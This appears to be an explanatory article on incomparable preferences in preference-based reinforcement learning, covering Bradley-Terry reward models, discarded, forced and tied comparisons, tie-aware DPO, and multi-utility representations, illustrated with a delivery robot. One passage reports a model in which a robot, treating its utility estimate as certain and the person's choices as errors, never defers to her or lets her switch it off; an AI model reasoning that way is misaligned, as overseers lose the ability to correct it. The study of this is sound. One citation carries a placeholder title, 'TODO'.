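# Incomparable policies in preference-based reinforcement learning

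## What does it mean for two policies to be incomparable?

Preference-based reinforcement learning methods train an artificial agent, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model, from a person's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function that assigns a number to each thing the agent does, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In the preference-based version, the person only compares behaviours. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011. It treats reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train large language models, as a broader category that grew out of preference-based reinforcement learning.

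Comparisons appeal to designers because reward numbers are often arbitrary. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) cites a medical study that assigned a reward of −60 to a patient's death. With comparisons, no such number is needed. Anyone can agree that a corner in football is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in. But a person may be unable to say whether a fast, risky delivery is better or worse than a slow, safe one, and she may not think them equally good either. The two deliveries are then incomparable, which means that neither is at least as good as the other. Two policies, the rules by which an agent acts, can also be incomparable, and a training method that has to deliver one policy must then choose between them without a ranking.

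### From comparisons to a policy

Researchers usually describe the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state and takes an action, and the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action. For a delivery robot, the state might be its position and the traffic around it, and the actions might be to drive on, brake or turn. A trajectory is one complete run, recorded as a sequence of states and actions. The running example is four of this robot's trajectories, or trips. Each trip has separate scores for speed and safety, and higher is better.

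| Trip | What happens | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | fast and safe | 4 | 4 |
| F | fast, with near misses | 4 | 2 |
| S | slow and safe | 2 | 4 |
| W | a crash | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the person who judges the robot ranks one trip above another only if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. She then ranks T above all the other trips and W below all the others. F is faster than S but less safe, so she does not rank those two against each other.

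A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It determines only a probability for each trip the robot might make, because the robot does not control the traffic and the rule itself may leave some choices to chance. The probability of a trip is the probability of its starting state multiplied, at every step, by the probability that the policy picks the recorded action and the probability that the recorded next state follows. Suppose the robot can leave its depot by the main road or by a back lane. The main road leads to T in 60% of runs, to F in 30% and to W in 10%, while the back lane always leads to S. A policy that tosses a fair coin to choose between them gives T a probability of 0.30, F 0.15, W 0.05 and S 0.50. Comparing two policies therefore means comparing two lotteries whose prizes are trips.

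The standard method gets from comparisons to a policy in two steps. It begins by fitting a reward model, a function that scores behaviour, to the person's answers about pairs of trips. The usual link between scores and answers is the Bradley-Terry model. For trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ with scores R(τ₁) and R(τ₂), it sets the probability that the person prefers τ₁ at

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(τ₂) − R(τ₁)))

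where R(τ) is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, often with a discount on later steps. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. The fitting procedure looks for the scores that make the recorded answers most probable taken together. As Kaufmann and colleagues point out, the formula allows for a noisy judge: someone who sometimes picks the worse trip does not contradict it, so long as she does so less often when the gap is wide.

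A reinforcement learning algorithm then searches for the policy with the highest expected score, which is the sum of each trip's score times its probability. If the fitted scores were 3 for T, 2 for F, 2 for S and 0 for W, the main road would earn 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.4, the coin toss 2.2 and the back lane 2.0, so the robot would learn to take the main road. In practice the two steps alternate, and the person answers new questions about new trips.

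Fürnkranz and colleagues describe this way of ranking policies as a double reduction. It turns every trajectory into a real number and every distribution over those numbers into its average. Any two real numbers can be ordered, so the procedure ranks every pair of policies, including pairs that the person could not rank. To keep track of those pairs, one has to go back to the comparisons and ask what answers they allow.

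### The four possible answers

The basic relation between trips is "at least as good as". It is a preorder if every trip is at least as good as itself and the relation is transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A partial order is a preorder in which no two different items are equally good. A preorder or partial order is total if it ranks every pair. The ranking of the robot's four trips is a partial order, but it is not total because one pair is unranked.

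Two yes-or-no questions cover every possible result of comparing policies A and B: is A at least as good as B, and is B at least as good as A? If only the first answer is yes, A is preferred, and if only the second is yes, B is preferred. If both are yes, the relation is indifference, and if both are no, the policies are incomparable. Fürnkranz and colleagues define preference, indifference and incomparability this way for trajectories.

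| Is A at least as good as B? | Is B at least as good as A? | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | A is better |
| no | yes | A is worse |
| yes | yes | indifferent |
| no | no | incomparable |

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi et al., 2026) lets the person judging an agent's behaviour choose among four labels when comparing two options: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Ordinary data collection allows only the first two labels, or at most the first three.

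Among the robot's trips, T is better than F, while F and S are incomparable. No two of the four trips are indifferent, but T and a trip identical to it except for the colour of the parcel would be. Professional evaluators sometimes already distinguish indifference from incomparability. Chess annotators, for example, have one symbol for a position with equal chances and another for a position whose evaluation is unclear. Fürnkranz and colleagues use chess notation to illustrate feedback without numbers.

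### The small-improvement test

Indifference and incomparability look much the same, since the person shows no preference in either case, but a small improvement to one of the options distinguishes them. Let S+ be a trip with a speed of 2.5 and a safety of 4, so that it is as safe as S and slightly faster. The person ranks S+ above S. If she had found F and S equally good, then by transitivity she would also rank S+ above F. But S+ is still slower than F (2.5 against 4) and safer (4 against 2), and she still cannot rank the two, so she did not find F and S equally good.

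No reward model with a single score per trip can reproduce that pattern. If it gives F and S the same score, say 2, and S+ a slightly higher one, say 2.2, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the person will prefer S+ to F with probability 0.55. Even a slight improvement to S raises the predicted probability above one half, whereas the person remains unable to rank the two trips.

Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, describes a consumer in the same position, who likes apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. For this consumer, trading two apples for three oranges is incomparable with trading two oranges for three apples, even if one of the trades yields four fruits instead of three.

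The improvement has to be small. If S becomes as fast as F, it turns into T, which beats F. Lederman notes that defenders of incomplete preferences generally expect a large enough gain on one side to settle a comparison, and he considers it implausible in many applications that every trade-off should block a ranking. The robot's judge is an extreme case, because she would withhold a ranking even at a speed of 3.9, where most people would probably prefer the slower trip. The test works for them too, provided that some improvements they clearly welcome still leave the two trips unranked. If half a point of speed is too little for the person to notice, her silence about S+ and F does not show that S and F are incomparable.

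According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), the statistician Leonard Savage discussed in 1954 how hard it is to tell indifference from incompleteness, and then chose to work with the relation "is not preferred to". This relation covers every pair of options, because nobody prefers each of two options to the other. But it can fail to be transitive when some options are incomparable, as in the robot example. The person does not prefer S+ to F, and she does not prefer F to S, so transitivity would imply that she does not prefer S+ to S. In fact, she does prefer S+ to S.

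An observer may be able to tell indifference from incomparability by a person's choices. *Indifference or indecisiveness* (Eliaz and Ok, 2006) shows this by relaxing the weak axiom of revealed preference, the usual consistency condition on choices. Economists had long believed that choices could never reveal the difference, because a person who has to choose always ends up with something. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) reports a more direct proposal, which counts two options as incomparable when the person would pay a small price to put off the decision, since an indifferent person has no reason to pay.

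### Why a person may have no ranking

Knowing that F and S are not equally good does not explain why the person cannot rank them. In the example, the cause is a conflict of values: she cares about both speed and safety, and each trip is better in one respect. She might also be unable to choose because she lacks information, for instance if the video of F stops before the robot reaches the door. The question might be ambiguous, since "which trip was better?" could mean better for the customer or better for the people on the pavement. Or she might waver or press the wrong key, and answer differently a minute later. A longer video supplies the missing information, a clearer question removes the ambiguity, and repeating the question averages out inconsistent answers. None of these remedies resolves the conflict of values, because the person already has all the relevant information and understands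 the question.

Tsoukiàs and Vincke separate conflict from ignorance in *A new axiomatic foundation of the partial comparability theory*, a 1995 formal logic paper in *Theory and Decision*. They imagine five examiners who give incomplete rankings of five candidates. One candidate counts as at least as good as another if three or more examiners place it at least as high and fewer than two place it strictly lower. In ordinary logic, this rule ranks one pair, ties another and leaves the remaining eight incomparable, but for different reasons. Candidates b and c are incomparable through ignorance, because too few examiners have ranked the pair in either direction. Candidates b and e are incomparable through conflict, because at least two examiners place b strictly higher and at least two place e strictly higher. Two truth values cannot record this difference, so Tsoukiàs and Vincke use four: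 true, false, neither and both.

The classification of ambiguity is less settled. Tsoukiàs and Vincke group it with conflicting information, alongside incoherence and preferences with several dimensions. Drago and colleagues cite them for the division, but group ambiguous requests with incomplete data and irrational judges, and reserve the other category for an inherent conflict between the alternatives. The later grouping is more useful for training an agent because it separates out the cases that better questions cannot resolve.

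Random error is the easiest way to explain incomparability away. People who face the same choice repeatedly do not always answer alike, as the psychologist Amos Tversky observed in 1969. The Bradley-Terry model treats this variation as noise in how people report a complete underlying ranking. Cailloux and Destercke grant that fluctuation alone would not refute this view, and they put more weight on reversals that follow a pattern. In one experiment, people considered a complete clean-up of a polluted beach for $750,000 a year and a partial one for $250,000. Of the 104 people who chose directly between the two programmes, 48% took the complete clean-up. Another 170 people saw one programme in full and the other with a figure missing, and supplied the figure that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied a preference for the complete clean-up in only 12% of cases.

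Noise around a fixed ranking would not depend on how people were asked, so many of these people probably had no settled ranking. A defender of completeness can reply that each way of asking brings out its own complete ranking, and that the researcher should stick to one way of asking. Cailloux and Destercke accept that this works in some psychological research, but they doubt that it suits systems that advise people, where the restriction may be hard to enforce or may produce behaviour that the user does not want.

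### The doubt about completeness

The completeness axiom assumes that a person can rank any two options or call them equal. It entered modern decision theory with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of a single utility function. They introduced completeness cautiously, asking the reader to accept "for the moment" the picture of an individual whose preferences cover everything (quoted by Cailloux and Destercke). *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) lists both among those who soon recognised that this picture is unrealistic, if only because people sometimes lack information about the options.

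Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, went further and built a parallel theory without completeness, which he called "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms in a passage that Lederman quotes. He argued that all the axioms describe real people inaccurately to some degree, but that the others state an ideal a rational person might wish to meet. He could not see why rationality should require someone to be able to compare every pair of options. In one of his examples, a person prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, prefers the lottery when the chances are swapped, and is unwilling to name the exact break-even point in between. His theory still assigns a number to every option, and a preferred option always receives the higher number, but an option can also have a higher number without being preferred.

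The robot must leave the depot by one road or the other, so its choice between F and S shows only that it had to do something. The same is true of a person's choice. The axiom is commonly defended on the grounds that people do choose in the end, but Aumann asked whether a person would be making a mistake if she chose without holding a preference. If not, her refusal to rank two trips is information about her values. Drago and colleagues draw that conclusion for reinforcement learning and treat the label "incomparable" as evidence that the judge's objectives conflict at that point.

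### How the gap reaches policies

An order on trips does not by itself determine an order on lotteries over trips. *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, by Drago, Mussi and Metelli, uses a cautious standard. It considers every scoring of the trips, with one number or several, that reproduces the person's order exactly. A policy is at least as good as another if its expected score is at least as high on every number of every such scoring. Two policies are incomparable if each has a higher expected score than the other on at least one number of at least one such scoring.

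Two policies can be incomparable because their outcomes have no ranking. A policy that always produces F and one that always produces S are incomparable because the two trips are, and no amount of data about how the robot drives will change that.

Two policies can also be incomparable when the person has ranked every outcome but hasn't said how much better one is than the next. Suppose T is better than F, and F is better than W, a crash. One policy produces T half the time and W half the time, and a second always produces F. If F is nearly as good as T, the second policy is better, but if F is barely better than W, the first is. The ranking is consistent with both cases, so the policies are incomparable. Aumann's cocoa drinker is in the same situation, ranking tea above cocoa and cocoa above coffee.

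The choice at the depot combines the two problems. Out of a hundred runs on the main road, about sixty are trips that are better than S, ten are crashes, which are worse than S, and thirty are fast trips with near misses, which the person has not ranked against S. Even if she decided how F compares with S, the main road and the back lane would remain incomparable, because she has not said how many fast, safe trips make up for a crash.

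## What happens today when a person will not say which behaviour is better?

The Bradley-Terry formula has only two outcomes, one for each trip the person might prefer. When she declines to choose between F and S, designers usually leave the pair out of the data, count it as half a win for each trip, make her pick one anyway, or add a third outcome to the formula and call the pair a tie. Whichever they do, the reward model still gives each trip a single score, so it either ranks one above the other or makes them equal.

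### Leaving the pair out

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), agents learned Atari games and simulated robot movement from contractors' comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. The contractors could pick one clip, call the two equally good, or say they could not compare them. A pick went into the database with full weight on the chosen clip, and an "equal" answer went in with half the weight on each. The database excluded pairs the contractors could not compare, and the paper does not report how many there were.

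Contractors had written instructions to click "tie" if the clips looked about the same, and "can't tell" if they did not understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. For a task in which the robot had to balance a pendulum, the instructions included a warning that there would be many "can't tells" because the pendulum would be off the side of the screen. It is reasonable to drop answers like these because they come from missing information.

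Conflicts of value were rarer, partly because the instructions settled many of them in advance. The instructions for a hopping robot put moving to the right first and used height only to break ties. Those for a four-legged robot put standing upright before speed. A delivery company could likewise tell its judge to put safety first. She would then rank S above F, but on the company's judgement rather than her own.

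Without such an instruction, discarding removes exactly the pairs in which speed and safety conflict. Suppose the reward model scores a trip by a weighted sum of the two. The robot's judge never trades speed against safety, so all her answers fit any choice of positive weights. With a weight of 0.55 on speed and 0.45 on safety, F scores 3.1 and S scores 2.9. If the weights are swapped, S scores higher. Whether the robot learns F or S depends on accidents of the training run, such as the network's starting values and the mix of trips in the data.

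The same thing happens in language models, where discarding is common. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, call it common practice, and Chen's conference slides name Llama 3 and Qwen 2 as models whose developers did it. The method they study, direct preference optimisation (DPO), fits no separate reward model. It scores a response by how much more probable the trained model makes it than a fixed reference model does:

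R(y) = β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Here π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model assign to response y, and β is a constant the designer sets. DPO adjusts the trained model until the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to these scores, fits the recorded answers.

In a 2024 preprint, Chen and colleagues tested how a model trained only on clear preferences handles pairs with no clear winner. The task was Chinese-to-English translation, with an automatic quality metric in place of a human judge. They sampled several translations of each sentence and treated those with the closest metric scores as tied. On held-out tied pairs, the difference between the model's scores for the two translations averaged only 0.7, but its standard deviation was 13.2. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 13 means near certainty, so the model gave most tied pairs a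 preference probability close to 0 or 1, although its training data had not ranked any pairs of that kind.

Discarding these answers can also waste the judge's time. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and sent people the pairs on which those models disagreed most. If a person answers "can't compare", neither the database nor the models' disagreement changes, so the method is likely to select similar pairs again.

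Drago and colleagues object that practical methods discard a pair regardless of why the person did not answer, which removes real conflicts of value from the data along with unclear clips.

### Half a win for each side

The half-and-half label that Christiano and colleagues used for "equal" answers keeps the pair in the data. Write d for the score of the first clip minus the score of the second, and σ for the logistic function, so that σ(d) is the Bradley-Terry probability that the person prefers the first clip. The training procedure then adds this penalty for the pair:

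−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

The penalty is smallest, at 0.69, when the two scores are the same. It rises to 0.81 at a difference of one point and to 1.13 at two points, whichever clip scores higher. The label therefore pulls the two scores together rather than leaving the comparison open. This is right when the clips really are equally good.

Giving F and S equal scores is wrong. The model then fails the small-improvement test because it predicts that the person will prefer S+, the slightly faster version of S, to F.

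Some algorithms also give half credit when they rank whole policies, but they add it to a count of wins and do not change any trip's score.

### Forcing an answer

Most preference data for language models contain no refusals, because the annotators have no way to refuse. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) describes conventional datasets as requiring one response to win. Chen and colleagues wrote in the preprint that annotation guidelines typically rule out ties explicitly. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, December 2025) still describes forced choice as the general practice in data for aligning AI systems. One exception is Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. It has buttons for a tie and for "both are bad", but none for "I can't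 compare these".

If a person has no ranking but is forced to choose and picks at random, her answers split roughly evenly. One vote for F and one for S add the same amount to the training penalty as two half-and-half labels. The fitted scores of F and S are therefore equal again, and the model again predicts that S+ beats F.

The designer might try to fix this by asking about S+ and F as well. Suppose the robot's judge answers each of the three questions the same large number of times. She picks S+ over S nine times out of ten, choosing S only by mistake, and splits evenly on the two pairs she cannot rank. The scores that best fit these answers are 0 for S, 0.58 for F and 1.15 for S+.

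| Pair | Her answers | The fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| S+ over S | 90% | 76% |
| F over S | 50% | 64% |
| S+ over F | 50% | 64% |

All three predictions are wrong. The model has put F halfway between S and S+, so it ranks F above S, which she never did, and it underestimates the strength of the one preference she does have. More answers in the same proportions would not change this, because in the Bradley-Terry model, if a trip has the same score as both S and S+, then S and S+ must also have the same score.

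The next stage of training makes matters worse because it treats a small difference in score like a large one. Suppose the robot can produce either F or S, and chooses F with probability q. Its expected score is q times the score of F plus (1 − q) times the score of S. If F is ahead, whether by 0.01 or by 10, the expected score is highest when q is 1, which means the robot always chooses F.

Leads of that kind arise by chance. If 100 forced answers split 53 to 47 in favour of F, the fitted lead is 0.12, and the robot takes F every time. Yet 100 tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about 60% of the time. With a fresh set of answers, the robot might just as easily have learned to take S every time.

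Designers of language models soften this effect by penalising the trained model for moving away from the reference model. The best policy then multiplies each response's original probability by exp(R/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. A large β keeps the model close to the reference model. At β = 0.1, the value Liu and colleagues use, a lead of 0.12 turns a 50–50 choice into about 77 to 23, and the lead of 0.58 in the table turns it into more than 99 to 1.

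### What people do when they may decline

All this matters only if people actually lack rankings, rather than just finding some questions tedious. Psychologists and economists have tested this by comparing people who must choose with people who may postpone the choice.

In *Choice under Conflict* (1992), Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked people to imagine that they were thinking of buying a CD player and passed a shop with a one-day sale. When the shop offered only a popular Sony player at $99, well below the list price, 66% said they would buy it and 34% said they would wait. A second group was also offered a top-quality Aiwa player at $169, which was also well below its list price. In that group, 27% chose the Sony, 27% chose the Aiwa and 46% preferred to wait. A third group saw the Sony next to an inferior Aiwa at its regular price of $105, and only 24% of them preferred to wait.

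| What the shop offers | Buy the Sony | Buy the Aiwa | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony alone | 66% | – | 34% |
| Sony and a good, dearer Aiwa | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| Sony and an inferior Aiwa | 73% | 3% | 24% |

People waited more often when the new product was hard to compare with the old one, and less often when the comparison was easy. The increase could not happen if each person gave every option a fixed score and chose the highest. A reward model fitted only to the purchases in the second row would give the two players exactly the same reward and would not reflect the 46% who bought neither.

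Ravi Dhar's *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option* (1997) similarly found that shoppers were more likely to choose nothing when the products on offer were close in overall attractiveness. This fits incomparability, but it is weaker evidence than the CD player result, because people who like two products equally may also put off choosing if they see no hurry to buy.

*Choice, Deferral, and Consistency* (Costa-Gomes et al., 2022) examined how being forced to choose affects people's answers. In experiments with real goods, some participants had to choose every time, while others could pay a small cost to defer. When the second group did choose, their choices were more consistent than the first group's. Their willingness to pay suggests incomparability, by the test that Cailloux and Destercke report. The gain in consistency is harder to interpret, because people who skip the hard questions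 will look more consistent on the rest, whether the skipped ones were hard because of conflicting values or a bad memory for prices. Either way, a dataset collected without an option to decline mixes firm answers with arbitrary ones and does not show a designer which to trust.

### How forced answers make a rational person look error-prone

Benavoli and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. They model a person who has two utility functions, which for the robot's judge would be speed and safety. She is fully rational in the sense that she never picks an option that is worse on both. When she has to choose between options she cannot compare, she takes the one with the higher weighted sum of the two utilities. The weight varies around an average from one question to the next.

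Suppose her weight on speed varies from day to day, with a mean of one half and a standard deviation of 0.1. She always picks S+ over S, because S+ is at least as good on both counts. She picks S+ over F only when her weight on speed is below 0.57, which happens about 76% of the time. At her average weight, S+ scores 3.25 while F and S both score 3, so S+ has the same lead in both comparisons. An observer who assumes a single fixed utility would conclude that she is always right when comparing S+ with S but wrong about a quarter of the time when comparing S+ with F, even though the lead is the same.

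The general result has the same form. To an observer, the probability that she picks x over y is approximately the normal distribution function of

(average-weight score of x − average-weight score of y) / (τ × |gain in speed − gain in safety|)

where the gains are those of x over y, and τ measures how much her weight varies. The denominator acts as the size of her apparent error. It tends to be large when one gain is positive and the other negative, which is exactly when the options conflict. Standard models do not allow for this. Christiano and colleagues, for instance, assumed a 10% chance of a random answer, the same for every pair of clips.

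The paper uses a game between a person and a robot to derive a consequence for safety. The robot can carry out a proposed action at once, keep the status quo by doing nothing, or defer to the person, who may then switch the robot off. Its goal is to maximise the person's utility. If the robot is uncertain about her utility and she never makes mistakes, deferring is always its best move. But if it treats her utility as known and her choices as sometimes mistaken, deferring is never best, because her intervention can only replace the right action with the wrong one. In 1,000 simulated games, a robot that learned from 30 noisy comparisons and kept only its best estimate of the person's utility never deferred.

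When a person is forced to choose, a robot can mistake changes in how she weighs different considerations for errors. If it also treats its estimate as certain, it stops consulting her, even though she has made no mistakes. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the person can report that she cannot compare two options, and the robot keeps two utilities. Deferring to a rational person is then never worse than the alternatives on both utilities.

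They conclude that the present procedure for aligning AI systems is "flawed from the start", which is more than the theorem supports. The failure requires both forced answers and a robot that ignores its own uncertainty. A robot that takes its uncertainty into account may defer in many cases even when answers are forced. Letting the person decline to answer doesn't help if the person really does make mistakes, because a robot with no uncertainty still does better by not deferring.

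One argument for forcing the judge to choose is that, over many questions, her choices reveal how she weighs the competing goals on average. A company that has to set one speed limit for all its robots might find that average useful. It is a good guide if it reflects a trade-off she would accept on reflection. But it may instead reflect the order of the clips or her mood that afternoon, and the robot will follow it either way.

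### A separate answer for ties

Statisticians met the problem long before anyone trained a robot on comparisons. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper argued in 1967 that a model without ties wastes the information in "no preference" answers, and they extended the Bradley-Terry model to include them. Roger Davidson proposed another extension in 1970. Both are easiest to write with the strength λ = exp(R), the exponential of a trip's score. In the Rao-Kupper model,

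P(1 preferred) = λ₁ / (λ₁ + νλ₂)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)λ₁λ₂ / [(λ₁ + νλ₂)(λ₂ + νλ₁)]

and in the Davidson model,

P(1 preferred) = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + 2ν√(λ₁λ₂))

P(tie) = 2ν√(λ₁λ₂) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + 2ν√(λ₁λ₂))

The parameter ν sets how readily the person declares a tie. Both models reduce to Bradley-Terry when ties are impossible, at ν = 1 for Rao-Kupper and ν = 0 for Davidson. In Rao-Kupper, a trip has to be ahead by log ν before its chance of a clear win reaches one half. Davidson keeps the ratio of wins to losses the same as in Bradley-Terry and reduces both by the same proportion to make room for ties. The models differ once one trip is ahead. The table gives the first trip's probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss, using the values that Chen and colleagues chose, ν = 3 for Rao-Kupper and ν = 1 for Davidson.

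| Model | Equal scores | First trip two points ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 50% / – / 50% | 88% / – / 12% |
| Rao-Kupper | 25% / 50% / 25% | 71% / 25% / 4% |
| Davidson | 25% / 50% / 25% | 53% / 39% / 7% |

Liu and colleagues used the Rao-Kupper model to calculate how forced answers distort a reward model when a person would sometimes have preferred to declare a tie. They assume that in those cases she chooses at random with equal odds. The Bradley-Terry model then underestimates every difference in score. With the tie parameter ν set to 5, a true difference of 1 is estimated as 0.58, and the shortfall approaches log((1 + ν²)/(2ν)), or about 0.96, as the true difference grows. Their correction adds the missing amount back during training and needs no new labels.

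Liu and colleagues tried the correction on Anthropic's public set of more than 160,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers, none of which was labelled a tie. A small language model with 160 million parameters picked the human favourite in 53.3% of test pairs under ordinary DPO and in 60.4% with the correction at ν = 5. For a larger model with 2.8 billion parameters, two other language models judged the answers and chose the corrected version's in 55.8% and 53.7% of the comparisons they decided. These gains are modest, and the researchers had picked ν = 5 because it did best on the test pairs.

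Chen and colleagues built both tie formulas into DPO, trained on clear and tied pairs together, and tested the result on translation and summarisation. Adding tied pairs to the training data made ordinary DPO worse but did not harm the two tie-aware versions, which matched ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone while staying closer to the reference model. Their score differences on unseen tied pairs were also more consistent, with the standard deviation falling from 13.2 to 1.3 for the Rao-Kupper version.

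The preprint also reports how well the scores sorted unseen translation pairs into clear preferences and ties, using a decision rule based on the Rao-Kupper model. The figures below are for β = 0.1.

| Training | Clear pairs correct | Tied pairs correct | All pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 60.1% |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 67.0% |
| Rao-Kupper version, clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 73.1% |

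Training on ties as well as clear pairs improved the model's handling of ties, but left it worse at recognising clear pairs than the model that had seen only those. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposed another extension of Bradley-Terry for the same purpose, which suggests that ties have become a recognised problem in language-model training.

Chen describes a translation experiment in the 2025 version that comes close to incomparability. Two responses counted as tied if different quality metrics ranked them in opposite orders, so these ties were really conflicts between standards, like the one between speed and safety. The tie-aware versions of DPO still beat ordinary DPO on every metric. For a developer who only wants better translations, treating a conflict as a tie may therefore be better than discarding the pair.

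A tie model still does not describe the person correctly. It can handle S+ alone by placing F between S and S+, close enough to both for ties to be likely. It fails when we add a second small improvement, S++, which is as safe as S and has a speed of 3. The judge ranks S++ above S+ and S+ above S, but cannot rank F against any of them. Suppose she picks the better trip 90% of the time in each of the two comparisons she can make. The model must then put the same gap between S and S+ as between S+ and S++. Wherever it places F, at least one of S and S++ is at least that far away. For that pair, the model predicts a clear preference at least 90% of the time, and so a tie at most 10% of the time, whereas she always declines to choose. Changing ν does not help, because the argument relies only on a wider gap making a clear preference more likely.

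Benavoli and colleagues describe two reasons a person may not rank two options. Their utilities may be too close for her to perceive a difference, or she may have several utilities, in which case she can see the difference and still have no ranking. Tie models describe the first case. Drago and colleagues model the second by giving "incomparable" a probability separate from the probability of a tie.

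### How much harm do rare gaps do?

A practical designer may object that a few awkward pairs don't justify this much trouble. Discarding a pair loses little, since Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed only three to five seconds for an average question and could quickly judge another pair instead. With 700 answers, their agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robot tasks. Half-and-half labels also do little harm. In the same experiments, a program that answered in place of the contractors often returned ties in Atari games, because many pairs of clips contained no points. Christiano and colleagues found that the reward model still learned a good deal from these ties, as long as they were not too common.

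The only published counts of ties in this group of studies are also small. Liu and colleagues asked two language models whether the responses in each pair of the Anthropic dataset were equally good. One found 847 ties and the other 3,553, about 0.5% and 2% of the pairs. The researchers expected so few ties to have a minimal effect on training, and had to build smaller datasets with a much higher share of ties to see any effect. When one of the models supplied the labels and the other judged the results, the tie-aware method won consistently once ties made up more than a fifth of the data, but it did slightly worse when the models swapped roles.

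If gaps in human judgement are that rare, the reply is a good one, at least for the reward model's average accuracy. But those counts come from language models, and the fourfold difference between them shows how much they depend on the labeller. The question was also whether two responses were *equally good*, and a careful labeller would answer "no" for F and S. A dataset can't show how common incomparable pairs are if its annotators had no way to report them.

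An average over a dataset is also a poor measure of the damage, because unranked pairs can make up a tiny part of the training data and a large part of the decisions that the trained agent has to make. The robot's four trips form six pairs, and only F and S are unranked. Suppose the robot learns to avoid crashes, and roadworks make the fast and safe trip impossible. It must then choose between F and S, the one pair that nobody ranked. Training tends to have this effect because it steers the agent away from behaviour that is worse on every count and leaves it to choose among the trade-offs.

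Even then the harm may be small. If the judge would be content with either trip, she won't object when the robot picks one for no good reason. But pedestrians on the route may object if an accidental lead of 0.12 makes every robot in the fleet go down the street at the speed of F. A designer can check for incomparable runs with little effort by giving annotators a "can't compare" button and counting how often they press it for pairs of the agent's best runs.

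## Can a reward with several components represent incomparability?

A single score always ranks F and S or makes them equal, but giving each trip several numbers, or components, allows them to be incomparable. One trip is at least as good as another if none of its components is lower, and it is better if at least one is also higher. If each trip is higher on some component, the two are incomparable.

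The robot's speed and safety scores already represent incomparability. F has (4, 2) and S has (2, 4), so neither is better. S+ has (2.5, 4) and S++ has (3, 4), so both beat S but not F. Two components are therefore enough to pass the small-improvement test.

Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, call an assignment of numbers a compatible utility if it reproduces the person's order exactly, meaning that A is at least as good as B if and only if no component of A is lower than the same component of B. Adding speed and safety gives T 8, F and S 6, and W 0. These sums keep every ranking the judge made, but they also make F and S equal, which hides the fact that she left that pair unranked, so the sum is not a compatible utility.

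### When do such components exist?

For a finite set of trips, a simple recipe always works. Make one component for each trip. On the component for trip X, give a 1 to every trip that is at least as good as X and a 0 to the rest. With the components in the order T, F, S, W, the robot's trips become

T = (1, 1, 1, 1), F = (0, 1, 0, 1), S = (0, 0, 1, 1), W = (0, 0, 0, 1).

If A is at least as good as B, then by transitivity A has a 1 on every component where B has a 1. If A is not at least as good as B, then A has a 0 on B's own component, where B has a 1.

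The recipe also works for infinitely many options, and it assumes only that the person's relation is a preorder. Evren and Ok (2011) proved in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations* that a set of utility functions can represent any preorder, and that countably many functions are enough if there are countably many options. Alcantud, Bosi and Zuanon (2015) restate this result in *Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations of preorders*. A judge who prefers T to F, F to S and S to T has no such representation, because comparing options component by component cannot produce a cycle.

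Economists usually also want the functions to be finite in number and continuous, so that a tiny change in an option never makes its score jump. Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, obtained continuous and semicontinuous results for preferences that are "not too incomplete". Evren and Ok later found the requirements "surprisingly weak", except when the set of functions has to be finite. Both conditions can be met for the robot's four trips.

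A policy is a lottery over trips, and for lotteries the components have to do more, since their expected values must reproduce the person's ranking. Von Neumann and Morgenstern suggested in 1944 that dropping completeness would lead to "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they did not develop it, and Aumann could not see how to work it out. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, published in 2004, supplied the missing theorem. It gives conditions under which a set U of utility functions exists such that, for any lotteries p and q,

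p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

where E_p(u) is the expected value of u under p. In other words, one lottery is at least as good as another only if all the functions agree that its expected value is at least as high.

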